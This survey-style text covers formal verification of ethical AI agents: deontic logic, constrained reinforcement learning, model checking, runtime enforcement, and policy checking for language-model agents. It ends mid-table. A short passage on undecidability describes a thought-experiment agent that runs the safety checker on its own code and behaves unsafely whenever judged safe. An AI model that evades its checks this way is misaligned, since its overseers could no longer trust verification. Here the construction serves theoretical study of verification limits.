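The earlier checks do not apply directly to a learning agent. AJPF checks statements about a BDI agent's beliefs and goals, but a neural network contains only numerical weights, with no entry for "harmful" and no ranking of principles. Researchers have therefore tried building obligations into the learning process, checking the finished policy from the outside, and correcting the agent's behaviour while it runs.

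### What an obligation means for a machine

Deontic logic, which Singh's Kantian system built on, has an operator each for obligation, permission and prohibition, written here as in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* by Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025):

- OB p: p is obligatory.
- PE p: p is permitted, which means that its opposite is not obligatory (¬OB ¬p).
- IM p: p is forbidden, which means that its opposite is obligatory (OB ¬p).

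OB p, which means that p is obligatory, does not imply that p is true. As Gupta and colleagues point out, people may fail to pay a parking fine they are obliged to pay. This makes the logic useful for checking agents, because a specification can state what an agent ought to do and a program can compare that with what the agent does.

The operators do not explain where obligations come from. One answer uses "sees to it that" logic, or stit, which Belnap, Perloff and Xu set out in 2001, according to *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024). Stit represents the future as a branching tree, in which each path is a possible history and each action rules some histories out. An agent sees to it that p if p holds in every history its action leaves open. In John Horty's version, each history also has a value, and an agent ought to bring about whatever its best actions guarantee.

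A well-known puzzle shows why "best" needs a definition. Ten miners are trapped together by rising water in either shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Rescuers can block one shaft, which saves all ten if they guess correctly and none otherwise. If they block neither, one miner dies and nine live. Horty's logic compares actions by dominance, where one action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the circumstances. No option dominates here, because the best choice depends on where the miners are. Comparing expected results gives an answer. If both shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) defines obligation as the action with the highest expected moral value.

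Expected value also suits reinforcement learning, which already averages over uncertain outcomes. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) based a deontic logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism, on expected value. They proposed using it to work out an agent's obligations, find where its policy conflicts with them, and change the policy to remove the conflicts.

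### A robot that earns more by breaking its obligation

Suppose a hospital robot delivers a parcel along two stretches of corridor. It can cover each stretch fast, in one minute and with a 5% risk of bumping into a patient, or slowly, in two minutes and with a 1% risk. A bump ends the trip. A delivery earns 100 points, and each minute reduces its value by a tenth.

The robot's obligation is to deliver the parcel without a bump with a probability of at least 0.92. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to statements about the future, the requirement is:

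P≥0.92(¬bump U delivered)

Here U means "until": no bump occurs before the delivery, and the delivery does take place.

| First stretch | Second stretch | Probability of success | Expected reward | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 73.1 | **broken** |
| fast | slow | 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 | 68.6 | met |
| slow | fast | 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 | 68.6 | met |
| slow | slow | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 | 64.3 | met |

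A robot trained only on the reward would go fast twice. An engineer could subtract points for each bump, but the robot would then trade bumps against speed, and the reward would still not include the limit of 0.92.

### Building the obligation into learning

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the reward for the agent's task and state the obligation separately in logic. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the obligation:

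1. Start with a policy that meets the obligation, found by maximising the probability of success.
2. At each state, calculate the probability of success for every available action, assuming that the agent follows its current policy afterwards.
3. Discard the actions whose probability is below the threshold.
4. Find the remaining action with the highest expected reward, and switch to it if that raises the reward.
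5. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing.

Their theorem states that the final policy meets the obligation and is a local optimum, meaning that changing the action at any single state would not increase the reward without breaking the obligation. A policy that differs at several states might still be better.

The delivery robot example shows a gap in the first half of this guarantee. The algorithm starts with the safest policy, which is to go slow on both stretches. At the start of the trip, switching to fast gives a 0.9405 probability of success, which passes the test, so the algorithm switches. At the midpoint, with only one stretch left, going fast gives a probability of 0.95, which also passes, so the algorithm switches there too. The robot now goes fast on both stretches, and its probability of success over the whole trip is 0.9025. On the next pass, going fast at the start fails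 the test, but the only alternative is going slow, which would lower the reward, so the algorithm keeps a policy that breaks the obligation.

This happens because the published test applies the threshold separately at each state, while the obligation concerns the whole trip. Recalculating the probability from the starting state before accepting any change would fix the problem. The algorithm would then stop at fast followed by slow, which earns 68.6, the most the obligation allows.

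The experiments did not expose this problem. Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm in two small environments, with four and six states, and compared the results with those of an exhaustive search of all policies. In the smaller environment, the algorithm found the best permitted policy. In the larger one, the agent had to reach a target state with a probability of at least 0.3. The algorithm met this requirement but stopped at a reward of 26.03, when the best possible was 78.71.

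Occasional random choices among the permitted actions helped the agent escape such dead ends. In a harder task, where it had to reach a goal without entering a hazard, it found the top policy in 42 of 100 runs under the best setting. The theorem covers only the version without random choices.

The algorithm also needs the exact probability of every transition, which a reinforcement learning agent normally has to discover by trial and error.

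Stit logic derives duties from values, which raises a philosophical difficulty too. If those values were the delivery rewards, the robot's duty would be to go fast twice. Makarova and Abbas therefore assume a second, implicit reward that represents moral value, and interpret the obligation as whatever would maximise it. The algorithm never constructs this reward. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this approach is circular, at least for obligations that no ordinary reward can express, because deciding which histories deserve a high moral value may require a logical statement of the obligation, which was supposed to follow from the values.

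### Learning obligations from reasons

An agent can also learn what its obligations are. Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes an agent that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge might fall into the water, and the agent might push them in if it collides with them.

The agent stores its obligations as default rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. One rule obliges it to rescue anyone who is in the water, and another obliges it not to push anyone off the bridge. When they conflict, the agent follows the higher-priority rule. If rescue ranks higher, the agent may push one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning, which Dargasz considers arguably justifiable.

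The agent learns its rules from feedback. If it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it what it should have done and which fact was a reason to do it, and the agent adds the corresponding rule. Separate components then carry out the obligations. A shield, which blocks forbidden actions, can enforce the rule against pushing, and a neural network trained to rescue people performs the rescues.

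This design makes part of a learning agent readable again, since anyone can inspect the rules and their order. The rescue network remains as opaque as any other, and the rules cannot include a threshold such as 0.92. Dargasz reports that a prototype learned its obligations and acted on them in simulation, though the experiments revealed limitations. The judge in these tests was a rule-based program, so the agent was recovering rules that someone had already written.

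A successor called GRACE separates the moral rules, the choice of actions and the enforcement into three modules, so the rules can apply to agents of almost any design, including language models. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* with an AI therapist that must weigh confidentiality against a patient's safety. They mention two proof-of-concept implementations but leave empirical evaluation to future work.

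*Formal Raising*, a proposal from October 2026, would use formal properties throughout the training of a language model. Only a small C program exists so far. It compares actions by strict priority, much as Ethan does, and also allows hard rules that no ordinary priority can outweigh. In one example, the program ranks lying to an attacker above revealing where someone is, because protecting life has priority over truthfulness, so it needs no special exception for such lies. If two actions break equally many rules at every level, the program reports that its principles do not settle the matter.

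In these examples, people had already labelled each action as a lie, a danger to life and so on. Drechsler and Plump propose using the program's verdicts as training examples and sending unsettled cases to a human teacher, but they trained no model this way. They say that verifying arbitrary internals of language models is unrealistic with current techniques.

### Checking a finished policy

A checker can also treat the policy as a black box. The tool COOL-MC searches the reachable states as AJPF does, but in each state it queries the policy for an action and follows only that action's possible results. Because the policy determines every action, only the outcomes are left to chance, and Storm, a probabilistic model checker like PRISM, can calculate the probability that a requirement holds. Simulation would only estimate that probability from a sample of runs.

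For the delivery robot that goes fast twice, this procedure would return 0.9025 and report that the obligation fails. It would not supply a better policy, so an engineer would have to retrain the robot or change its policy and run the check again.

*COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to reinforcement-learning policies for maintaining a network of bridges. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses it on networks whose weights a language model wrote directly, without training. The language model receives a description of the task and the requirement, writes the weights, and revises them if the check fails. In all 18 runs, across two language models and three simulated environments, the first attempt produced a policy with the highest achievable probability of success.

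A harder test required the agent to maintain a fuel reserve, and the procedure found a satisfactory policy in all six runs. In one run, a correction step raised the network's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4%, but the network then violated the fuel requirement. One round of feedback from the model checker corrected the violation. An accuracy score would not have shown that the network's few mistakes occurred in states that mattered.

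The result holds only for the task the checker examined. Gross also tried six policies written for two transport jobs on a version with three, and four of them still succeeded with certainty. The method needs a finite model of the environment with all its probabilities, and it does not establish whether that model matches the real world. The requirements it checked concerned safety and task success, so the experiments show that the technique works on neural policies but do not test it on a moral principle.

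In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) check ethical properties of systems built from data. Their logic combines obligation, permission and prohibition with operators for time, and they use it to define fairness and explainability. They applied it to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and to a system that predicts loan outcomes. Using an automated theorem prover, they found that both systems violated some of the fairness and non-discrimination properties. They demonstrated this on existing software, but these systems make predictions about people and, unlike a robot, do not choose a sequence of actions.

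### Correcting the agent while it runs

Runtime enforcement leaves the policy as it is and intervenes when a rule applies. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built such a system for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Its nine rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, abbreviated to SLEEC. Each has a default and may have exceptions. One rule for training sessions, paraphrased, reads:

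- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage them,
- unless the robot has already encouraged them, in which case ask them on the screen how to continue,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

In each cycle of the enforcer's loop, a monitor converts sensor data into yes-or-no conditions, a formal model of the rules determines which obligation applies, and an executor sends the robot the corresponding tasks, which override its existing plans. The rules are separate from the robot's own program, so people can change them while the robot is running. The robot could use a learned policy under the enforcer, though the tests did not involve one.

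De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases with random conditions and used the rules to work out the correct response to each. The enforcer gave the correct response every time, with an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. In further tests with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, which would be a problem only for sets much larger than those in use.

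This evidence comes from testing, so it is weaker than a proof over all cases. The tests used a small wheeled robot in place of the humanoid, under simulated conditions. The humanoid demonstrated only the training rule, in a prototype that could not yet handle time limits.

The tests also cannot show that the rules are right. Under the formal reading, an exception counts only if all the exceptions before it also apply. Suppose a patient completes every repetition and then feels pain. The exception about too few repetitions does not apply, so the enforcer never reaches the exception about physical problems, and the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions. They say the robot's ordinary program should handle severe problems.

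A mealtime rule has a similar structure. Under its last exception, the robot alerts a nurse if the patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but only when the patient is in the dreaming stage of sleep. If the patient is awake, this rule only has the robot remind them to eat. Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the set, suggested changes, and then generally found it clear and correct.

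For the delivery robot, a designer might write "if a patient is close ahead, slow down". The robot would still prefer to go fast, but the enforcer would override it near patients. To raise the probability of success from 0.9025 to 0.92, the rule would have to prevent a little under a fifth of the bumps. Whether it does depends on how well the sensors detect patients and how quickly the robot can slow down, and the rule covers neither. An engineer could find out by running the probabilistic check on the robot and the enforcer together.

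### Written policies for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, for example to cancel an order. Its operator usually has a policy written in ordinary prose. Several systems from 2026 translate such policies into logic and check the agent's proposed calls against them before the calls run. The policies mostly concern business rules and security, but a moral rule would be translated and checked in the same way.

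The systems differ in how much they check at once. *interwhen* (2026) describes a language model that writes a small checking program for each rule, such as one that verifies where a refund will go before the agent cancels an order. *Sapien* (2026) allows a call only if the series of calls so far fits a permitted pattern. *Soteria* (2026) checks the entire plan before the agent begins, verifying that every call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck partway, and that every way the plan could unfold complies with the policy.

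The translation may misstate the policy, the facts supplied to the checker may be wrong, or the check itself may fail. Logic gives firm guarantees only for the check. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that translation by a language model "carries no formal guarantee", since the model may omit a condition or invent a rule. The system therefore tests whether each requirement in the prose has a matching formal rule and whether each formal rule has a basis in the prose.

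In *interwhen*, a language model also writes a proof in the proof assistant Lean that the checking program matches its specification. But a language model wrote that specification too, so the proof would succeed even if the program and the specification both got the policy wrong.

If a model translated each rule correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would translate a 50-rule policy without any errors only about 61% of the time.

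Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, look for mistranslations without a correct version for comparison. They translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tried this on Texas transport law and Texas parks and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. This shows that the test detects real changes in meaning, but the ratio is not an error rate, and a rule that the model misread the same way twice would still pass.

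Errors can also come from the facts supplied to the solver. In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a language model reads each request and fills in the facts, and a solver derives the decision from them. *Sapien* similarly uses a language model as a classifier for some conditions. If the model wrongly records that a customer gave consent, the solver will draw a valid conclusion from a false premise.

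*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) separates these sources of error, though for a checker of written answers instead of an agent's actions. Other methods in the comparison had rates of around 10% for either wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting answers. The new checker made far fewer mistakes, and the analysis traces 41 of them to their causes:

| Mistake | Cause | Cases |
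|---|---|---|
| Accepted a bad answer | model altered the answer while passing it to the checker | 23 |
| Rejected a good answer | model misjudged a condition about meaning | 12 |
| Rejected a good answer | no working checker, and the model standing in for it was wrong | 4 |
| Rejected a good answer | model added a requirement that the instruction did not contain | 1 |
| Rejected a good answer | model altered the answer while passing it to the checker | 1 |

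Only one of the 41 came from misreading the instruction. The most common cause was a copying error, which a conventional program could prevent by passing the answer directly to the checker.

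## What does a proof of ethical choice leave unproved?

All 41 of those mistakes arose in the steps around the check, and none was an error of logic. Proofs about ethical robots are weak in similar places: the information that reaches the agent, the model of its surroundings, and the statement that someone chose to prove.

### Good intentions and false beliefs

Fisher and colleagues verified what an agent believes, not what its actions cause. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, objects that such a proof can guarantee nothing about behaviour. An agent could have a small decision module with two outputs, "choose a good action" and "choose a bad action". Its developers could write the module so that it always outputs "good", and prove that it does. The agent's intentions would then be provably good, but its behaviour would depend entirely on the code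 outside the module. Jilk thinks layered designs like that of Fisher and colleagues improve on this case but still leave out the hard part of interpreting the world and acting in it.

The verified robots are less extreme than Jilk's case, because their modules compare real options and a wrongly ordered rule would make the proof fail. But the objection does apply to the facts those modules receive.

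One reply is to verify separately how the system gets its facts. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher proposed a design in which an "arbiter" compares the options, and each ethical concern, such as safety or privacy, has its own component to gather evidence. Engineers could model-check the arbiter and assess each evidence component by a method that suits it. The methods would have to differ because a simulator can predict a collision but is little use for judging whether an action threatens someone's free will. Dennis and Fisher found that existing systems gathered evidence in very simple ways or were given it.

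If a robot always chooses correctly when its beliefs are true, and its beliefs are true 99% of the time, the combined guarantee covers 99% of its decisions. That figure doesn't account for how serious the errors are, and some false beliefs matter far more than others. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a car that misreads a give-way sign, where mistaking it for a stop sign is much less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. A false belief can also follow from correct recognition, such as when a car detects a person pictured on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road.

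### When the model leaves something out

Dennis and colleagues could check only a simplified grid, not the e-pucks' arena, and a proof covers only what its model includes. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for catching space debris, for which researchers formalised 20 requirements. Some of these seemed satisfactory in simulation, but tests on a physical arm revealed the hardware's limits.

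Monitors that run alongside the robot can detect when an assumption of the proof stops being true. In the debris project, they detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. But the robot must then respond, and the usual fallback of stopping may let someone come to harm.

A model can also cover too short a time. The consequence engine looks only one action ahead, so harmless actions can lead to a position where every option lets someone come to harm, as in the grid study. The rule does not detect such positions in advance. The property "always choose the least harmful action" still holds there, because some option is still the least harmful.

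Short-sightedness can also cause the opposite mistake. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) point out in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that a utilitarian who judged each action separately would reject one that does some harm now but makes a much larger benefit possible later. They therefore judge whole plans.

Jilk's formalism includes a condition that rules out traps. A code of conduct is "viable" if an agent that has complied so far always has a next action that will also comply, whatever happens. (The printed formula is slightly weaker because it lets the right action depend on an observation that arrives afterwards, but the proof needs the stronger version given here.) A checker can test a finite model for viability by searching for a reachable state in which every action breaks a rule. To detect traps itself, the robot would have to look further ahead. The e-puck engine could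 simulate 30 actions in half a second, but simulating every sequence of two actions would mean 900 pairs and take 15 seconds.

### Are the rules right?

A perfect model would still not show that the agent follows the right rules. Nor is it enough for the people affected to approve the rules, since they could miss a flaw like the one in the smart home that would not evacuate. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher proposed checking two classes of property:

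- **Correct implementation.** The program applies the chosen theory or ranking faithfully. This usually means that it always picks the option that the theory counts as least unethical.
- **Correct rules.** In a specific scenario where the developers have identified the right course of action, the agent takes it.

A model checker can cover every variation of a scenario's circumstances instead of testing only one, as it did for the smart home and for the aircraft that was low on fuel.

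An agent can pass a scenario with many different rankings of its principles. The aircraft had four principles, which protected people, animals, the aircraft itself and property. In the version that Dennis and Fisher describe, each landing site violated at most one principle, either the one on people or the one on property. Four principles can be ranked in 75 ways if ties are allowed, and 31 of these put people above property. An aircraft with any of these 31 rankings would pass, even if it ranked protecting itself above protecting people.

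Six scenarios, one for each pair of principles, would settle the order of all four, provided that people agreed on the right answer to each. People often disagree, as Dennis and Fisher note about the trolley problems. Ranking twenty principles this way would take 190 scenarios, and no number of scenarios would reveal a consideration that nobody thought to include in the model.

### Comparing the agent with experts

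Another way to validate an agent is to compare its choices with those of professional ethicists. Anderson and Anderson used an "ethical Turing test" on the principles that ethicists had helped their system GenEth learn. The machine passes if a significant number of its preferred actions in dilemmas match an ethicist's.

Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) agreed with the system's. One of the five had worked on the project, and about 60% of the questions came from cases used in training. Even if the project's ethicist agreed every time, the other four would still have agreed in 85% of their answers. The Andersons call this verifying the principles, but it is closer to validation because it tests whether the principles are right. The result is good evidence that ethicists agree with most of the system's answers to these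 questions. It is weaker evidence about new cases, and the 17 disagreements might include serious ones.

In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi compare an agent's rules with experts' rules instead of comparing answers. Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot estimates the risk from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition. It accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the illness is severe" can be true to any degree from 0 to 1.

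Dyoub and Lisi turned the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions through rules to conclusions. They used it to look for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules, and found none. They then compared the rules with a reference model they had discussed with domain experts. The reference model included a factor that the robot's rules lacked, the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. The original robot would have accepted every refusal when the immediate risk was low, but under the reference model it should try again later if the long-term consequences are medium or high.

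After adding this factor, they ran two numerical checks, and one failed. For a particular patient, "try again later" should have been true to a degree above 0.7, but the rules gave 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the robot's model contains errors. However, the corrected rules have the same numbers as the experts' rules, so the experts' reference model fails the same check, and the fault may lie in that model.

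### Why no checker works for every agent

Even if everyone agreed on the rules, Jilk proves that no program could correctly report, for every possible agent, whether it always follows them.

Jilk treats an agent's life as a history of alternating actions and observations, and a code of conduct as a set of good histories. An agent complies with the code if, starting from any good history, it always acts so that the history stays good. No algorithm can decide for every agent whether it complies, as long as the code is viable and rules something out. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any property of what they compute that some programs have and others lack.

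Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain the idea with an agent designed to defeat the checker:

1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists.
2. Build an agent that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the agent's own code.
3. If the result is "safe", the agent does something unsafe. If the result is "unsafe", it behaves safely.
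4. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it was not perfect.

The same kind of limit can affect the robot's own choice. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) construct a variant of the trolley problem in which one of two options is clearly better but no algorithm can work out which. They admit the situation is artificial.

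These results concern arbitrary agents, but engineers do not have to build arbitrary ones. Jilk accepts that people can still prove things about a particular agent. An agent that never acts, for example, is easy to verify. The robots that researchers have verified avoid the problem because their models have finitely many states, so a search through them must end.

Melo and colleagues recommend that developers combine only parts they have already proved, and limit the number of steps so that the program always halts. Developers could also add a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default. Jilk describes a similar governor, installed just before the motors. Engineers would verify it once, and the proof would remain valid as the agent learned. Both filters need a rule that a computer can evaluate for every proposed action, and an acceptable action to fall back on. When a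 robot is near someone walking towards a hole, the acceptable fallback changes from moment to moment.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that making a design finite helps verification less than it seems to. An algorithm can check one finite system, but no algorithm can certify a requirement across all finite systems, and an AI that rewrites itself might become any of them. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. Taken literally, this conclusion is too strong, because an agent that alternates forever between two programs, each proved safe, keeps changing and stays safe. The theorem rules out a general method for certifying all self-modifying systems, and the ethical robots that researchers have verified do not rewrite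 themselves.

### How quickly the cases multiply

For these robots, the more pressing limit is size. A consequence engine with k actions, each of which can have any combination of m outcomes, faces 2^(k × m) possible sets of predictions. The times in this table scale up from the two hours that one check of the 2015 engine took:

| Actions | Outcomes | Combinations | Time for one property |
|---|---|---|---|
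| 4 | 4 | 65,536 | 2 hours |
| 5 | 4 | about 1 million | 32 hours |
| 5 | 5 | about 34 million | 6 weeks |
| 6 | 6 | about 69 billion | 239 years |

Every yes-or-no fact about the context doubles the number again. The NAO governor has the same problem. There are 13 consistent ways to rank three tasks under one law, and 75 ways to rank four. With three laws, there are 2,197 combinations for three tasks and 421,875 for four. Each proof for three tasks took about three days, so each proof for four would take well over a year.

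Deductive proof can avoid this growth. The definition of the consequence engine's filter implies that no action the filter keeps can do people more total harm than one it rejects, however many actions and outcomes there are. But someone would still have to prove that the code matches the definition.

Judging whole plans is harder again, because the checker may have to ask what would have happened without parts of the plan. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel illustrate this with a plan that lights a room with both a lamp and a candle so that an object is visible. Removing either light changes nothing, so neither seems necessary, and only removing both shows that the object is visible because the room is lit. In general, a checker must consider every subset of the steps, and a plan of 20 steps has more than a million. They worked out how hard it is to judge a given plan under six principles:

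| Principle | The plan is impermissible if … | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | any action is bad in itself | polynomial |
| Do no harm | leaving out some actions would have avoided a harm | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | the goal depends on a harmful effect | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | a harm is a means, or one of four simpler conditions fails | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | any reachable outcome is better | PSPACE-complete |
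| Asimov's First Law | any other plan would avoid a harm that this one leaves | PSPACE-complete |

"Polynomial" time grows moderately, here in proportion to the plan's length. For a co-NP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to confirm but can be hard to find or rule out. For a PSPACE-complete problem, even confirming a counterexample may be slow, because the better plan it consists of can be extremely long. No known method solves either kind of problem quickly in every case, although many individual cases are easy.

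The easiest principle to check ignores consequences. The strictest, Asimov's law, permits no plan at all in a trolley problem, because whichever plan is chosen, someone dies whom another plan would have saved.

The checks can also show why a plan violates a principle. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes expressing each principle as a formula and evaluating it over the plan. If the formula fails, researchers can extract the cause, for example that the plan involves lying and lying is bad.

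### What AI-written proofs change

Jilk warned in 2016 that developers would have to write a separate proof for every new version of an agent, which would be very laborious without a breakthrough in theorem proving. Language models now do much of this work, as in the study of Gödel's argument and in *interwhen*. A proof assistant rejects a faulty proof whether a person or a model wrote it.

This makes deductive proof a realistic alternative to searches that would take years. A model could prove that an engine's code works for any number of actions, and repeat the proof whenever the code changed. Another good candidate for formal proof is the transitivity of the NAO governor's ranking, which Bremner and colleagues proved only informally.

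Even when proofs become easier to produce, designers still have to decide what to prove. Jilk uses the rule "never kill a human" as an example. A designer could list the ways of killing, but no list would be complete. The designer could instead forbid the agent to cause a death, but would then have to define "cause", and HERA's treatment of the sinking boat showed how much can depend on that definition. The designer could use a model to prove that an agent complies with either version of the rule, but the proof would not show which version people want.

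Rice's theorem also limits AI, because it applies to every algorithm. No proof can establish that a camera will recognise a person in the rain, so that has to be tested physically.

### Proofs in certification today

Developers of safety-critical systems usually present regulators with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. A proof of ethical choice could be one piece of evidence, alongside simulations, physical tests and monitoring records. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that nobody has settled how to combine such evidence. It is unclear how much confidence each method adds, or whether two methods applied to one system test the same property.

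Current standards offer some guidance. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, IEEE 7009 covers the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, and the British standard BS 8611 is a guide to the ethical design of robots. But ISO's general model of software quality, revised in 2023, lists nine characteristics, including safety and security but not ethics. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, existing standards are poorly suited to adaptive and learning systems, and ethics will need its own standards and assurance arguments.

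Nuclear industry practice is closer to what the verified designs offer. For a robot that inspects nuclear plants, the safety system must be physically separate from the controller and independent of it. An ethical governor is also separate from the rest of the system, so engineers could present its proof without verifying the whole robot.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* grew out of a workshop in June 2024. Its roadmap places standard templates for evidence within ten years, reusable patterns for assurance cases in ten to twenty years, and broad acceptance by regulators more than twenty years away. AI-written proofs may shorten some of the technical work, but much of the delay the participants foresaw lies in convincing regulators and updating their rules.

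## What goes wrong when safety is the only rule?

Even if a robot's sensors and simulator were accurate, and a checker had confirmed that it always takes the action least harmful to people, it would still behave badly in some ordinary situations, because the verified property concerns only harm.

### Two people, one rescue

A rule to minimise harm to people cannot rank two actions that do equal harm. Suppose two people are walking towards the hole and the robot has time to block only one. With the 2015 engine's severities, either rescue means one collision and one fall, with a total severity of 14 for the humans and 4 for the robot. The engine keeps both actions, and the robot takes the one that leaves it closer to its goal. If it is on its way to collect a parcel, it rescues the person on the parcel's side of the hole.

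Other versions of the rule lead to different choices. In the e-puck trials, noise determined which stand-in the robot went to, and the robot often saved neither. The NAO engine favoured the person farther from danger. If the robot could stop either one walker a metre from danger or the other at 30 cm, the engine's curve would give total safety values of 1.08 and 0.70 respectively, so the robot would stop the first and leave the second in danger. When Vanderelst and Winfield programmed both walkers to move at the same speed, small random differences in their actual speeds determined the robot's choice. Each engine minimised harm by its own measure, but nobody had chosen errands, noise or distance as a fair way to decide whom to save.

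The property proved in 2015 does not settle the choice either. It allows the engine to select an action that puts a human in the hole only if every alternative does too. Here every action does, so the property would hold even for a robot that stood still and let both people fall. The 2015 engine would move, because its scoring gives two falls a total of 20, but the property does not require it to.

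### Harms that the score leaves out

Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in a smoker's home. People are generally free to smoke in their own homes, although society tries hard to inform them of the risks. Dennis and Fisher suggest the robot might check whether the owner knows the dangers and, if so, let them smoke.

A robot with only a safety rule would hide its owner's cigarettes if its simulator could predict the damage from smoking. Asking whether the owner understood the risk would not change the decision, because smoke is just as harmful to someone who does, and the rule depends only on harm.

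The safety score also omits privacy and dignity. A robot that watches someone bathe reduces the predicted harm, because the person may slip, but the score doesn't include the indignity. Adding privacy to the score would require a way to predict its loss. Dennis and Fisher think simulating flows of information might be enough on social media, but probably not within a family or among health workers.

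A care robot might also have to decide whether to bring its patient a fourth glass of wine. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins raised this case in arguing against building moral machines, and several researchers replied separately in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Susan and Michael Anderson see a conflict between respecting the patient's autonomy and preventing harm. They would have the robot follow the doctor's instructions, such as calling the doctor if the patient starts drinking heavily while on medication that makes this dangerous.

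Erica Neely thinks the answer depends on the robot's job. A robot that looks after someone's health should probably refuse to bring the wine, since the patient agreed to its care. One that serves as an extra pair of hands should bring it, just as a mechanical grabber picks up whatever its user reaches for. In palliative care, the long-term damage from drinking would hardly matter. A robot that only minimised physical harm would refuse in all three cases.

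### Limits that the designers acknowledged

Dennis and colleagues state several of these limits in their 2015 paper. One is that the engine gives an outcome the same severity score whatever the circumstances. A collision scores 4 whether the robot knocks into a stranger or bumps a patient who has asked it to stay close. They expect this to be too simple for many situations, especially in the home, where privacy can conflict with a duty to report. A robot that finds its owner drunk on the floor may have to choose between telling a relative and keeping quiet.

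They also point out that the engine cannot rank a very bad outcome for the robot above a minor one for a person. Their example is a robot that could escape destruction by moving "too close" to someone. Suppose that coming too close scores 1 for the human and destruction scores 1,000 for the robot:

| Action | Human total | Robot total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 1,000 |
| Move past the person | 1 | 0 |

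The engine compares the human totals first and discards the second action, so the robot stays put and is lost. Raising the 1,000 to a million would not change the decision, because the engine never compares the robot totals.

The paper lists three further limits: the engine depends on its simulator, evaluates only one action ahead, and relies on priorities set outside it. The paper does not mention free choice, which Dennis and Fisher discussed three years later.

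### A worked illustration: the robot at the door

Suppose an elderly man wants to go for a walk. His care robot can leave him alone, with a predicted harm of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or block the door, with a predicted harm of 0. If safety has strict priority, the robot blocks the door. It would do the same every day, even if the predicted harm of leaving him alone were only 0.001. Adding liberty as a second, lower-ranked concern would not help, because the robot would consider it only when both options had the same predicted harm.

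The designer could add a threshold, so that the robot acts only if this reduces the predicted harm by more than 0.2. Alternatively, the designer could give liberty a weight. The robot would then minimise

total cost = predicted harm + w × liberty lost

where keeping the man indoors counts as 1 unit of lost liberty and w is 0.2. The table compares the three rules on his walk and on two other cases.

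| Case | Harm if the robot does nothing | Harm if it acts | Liberty lost if it acts | Strict priority | Threshold of 0.2 | Weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | blocks door | lets him go | lets him go |
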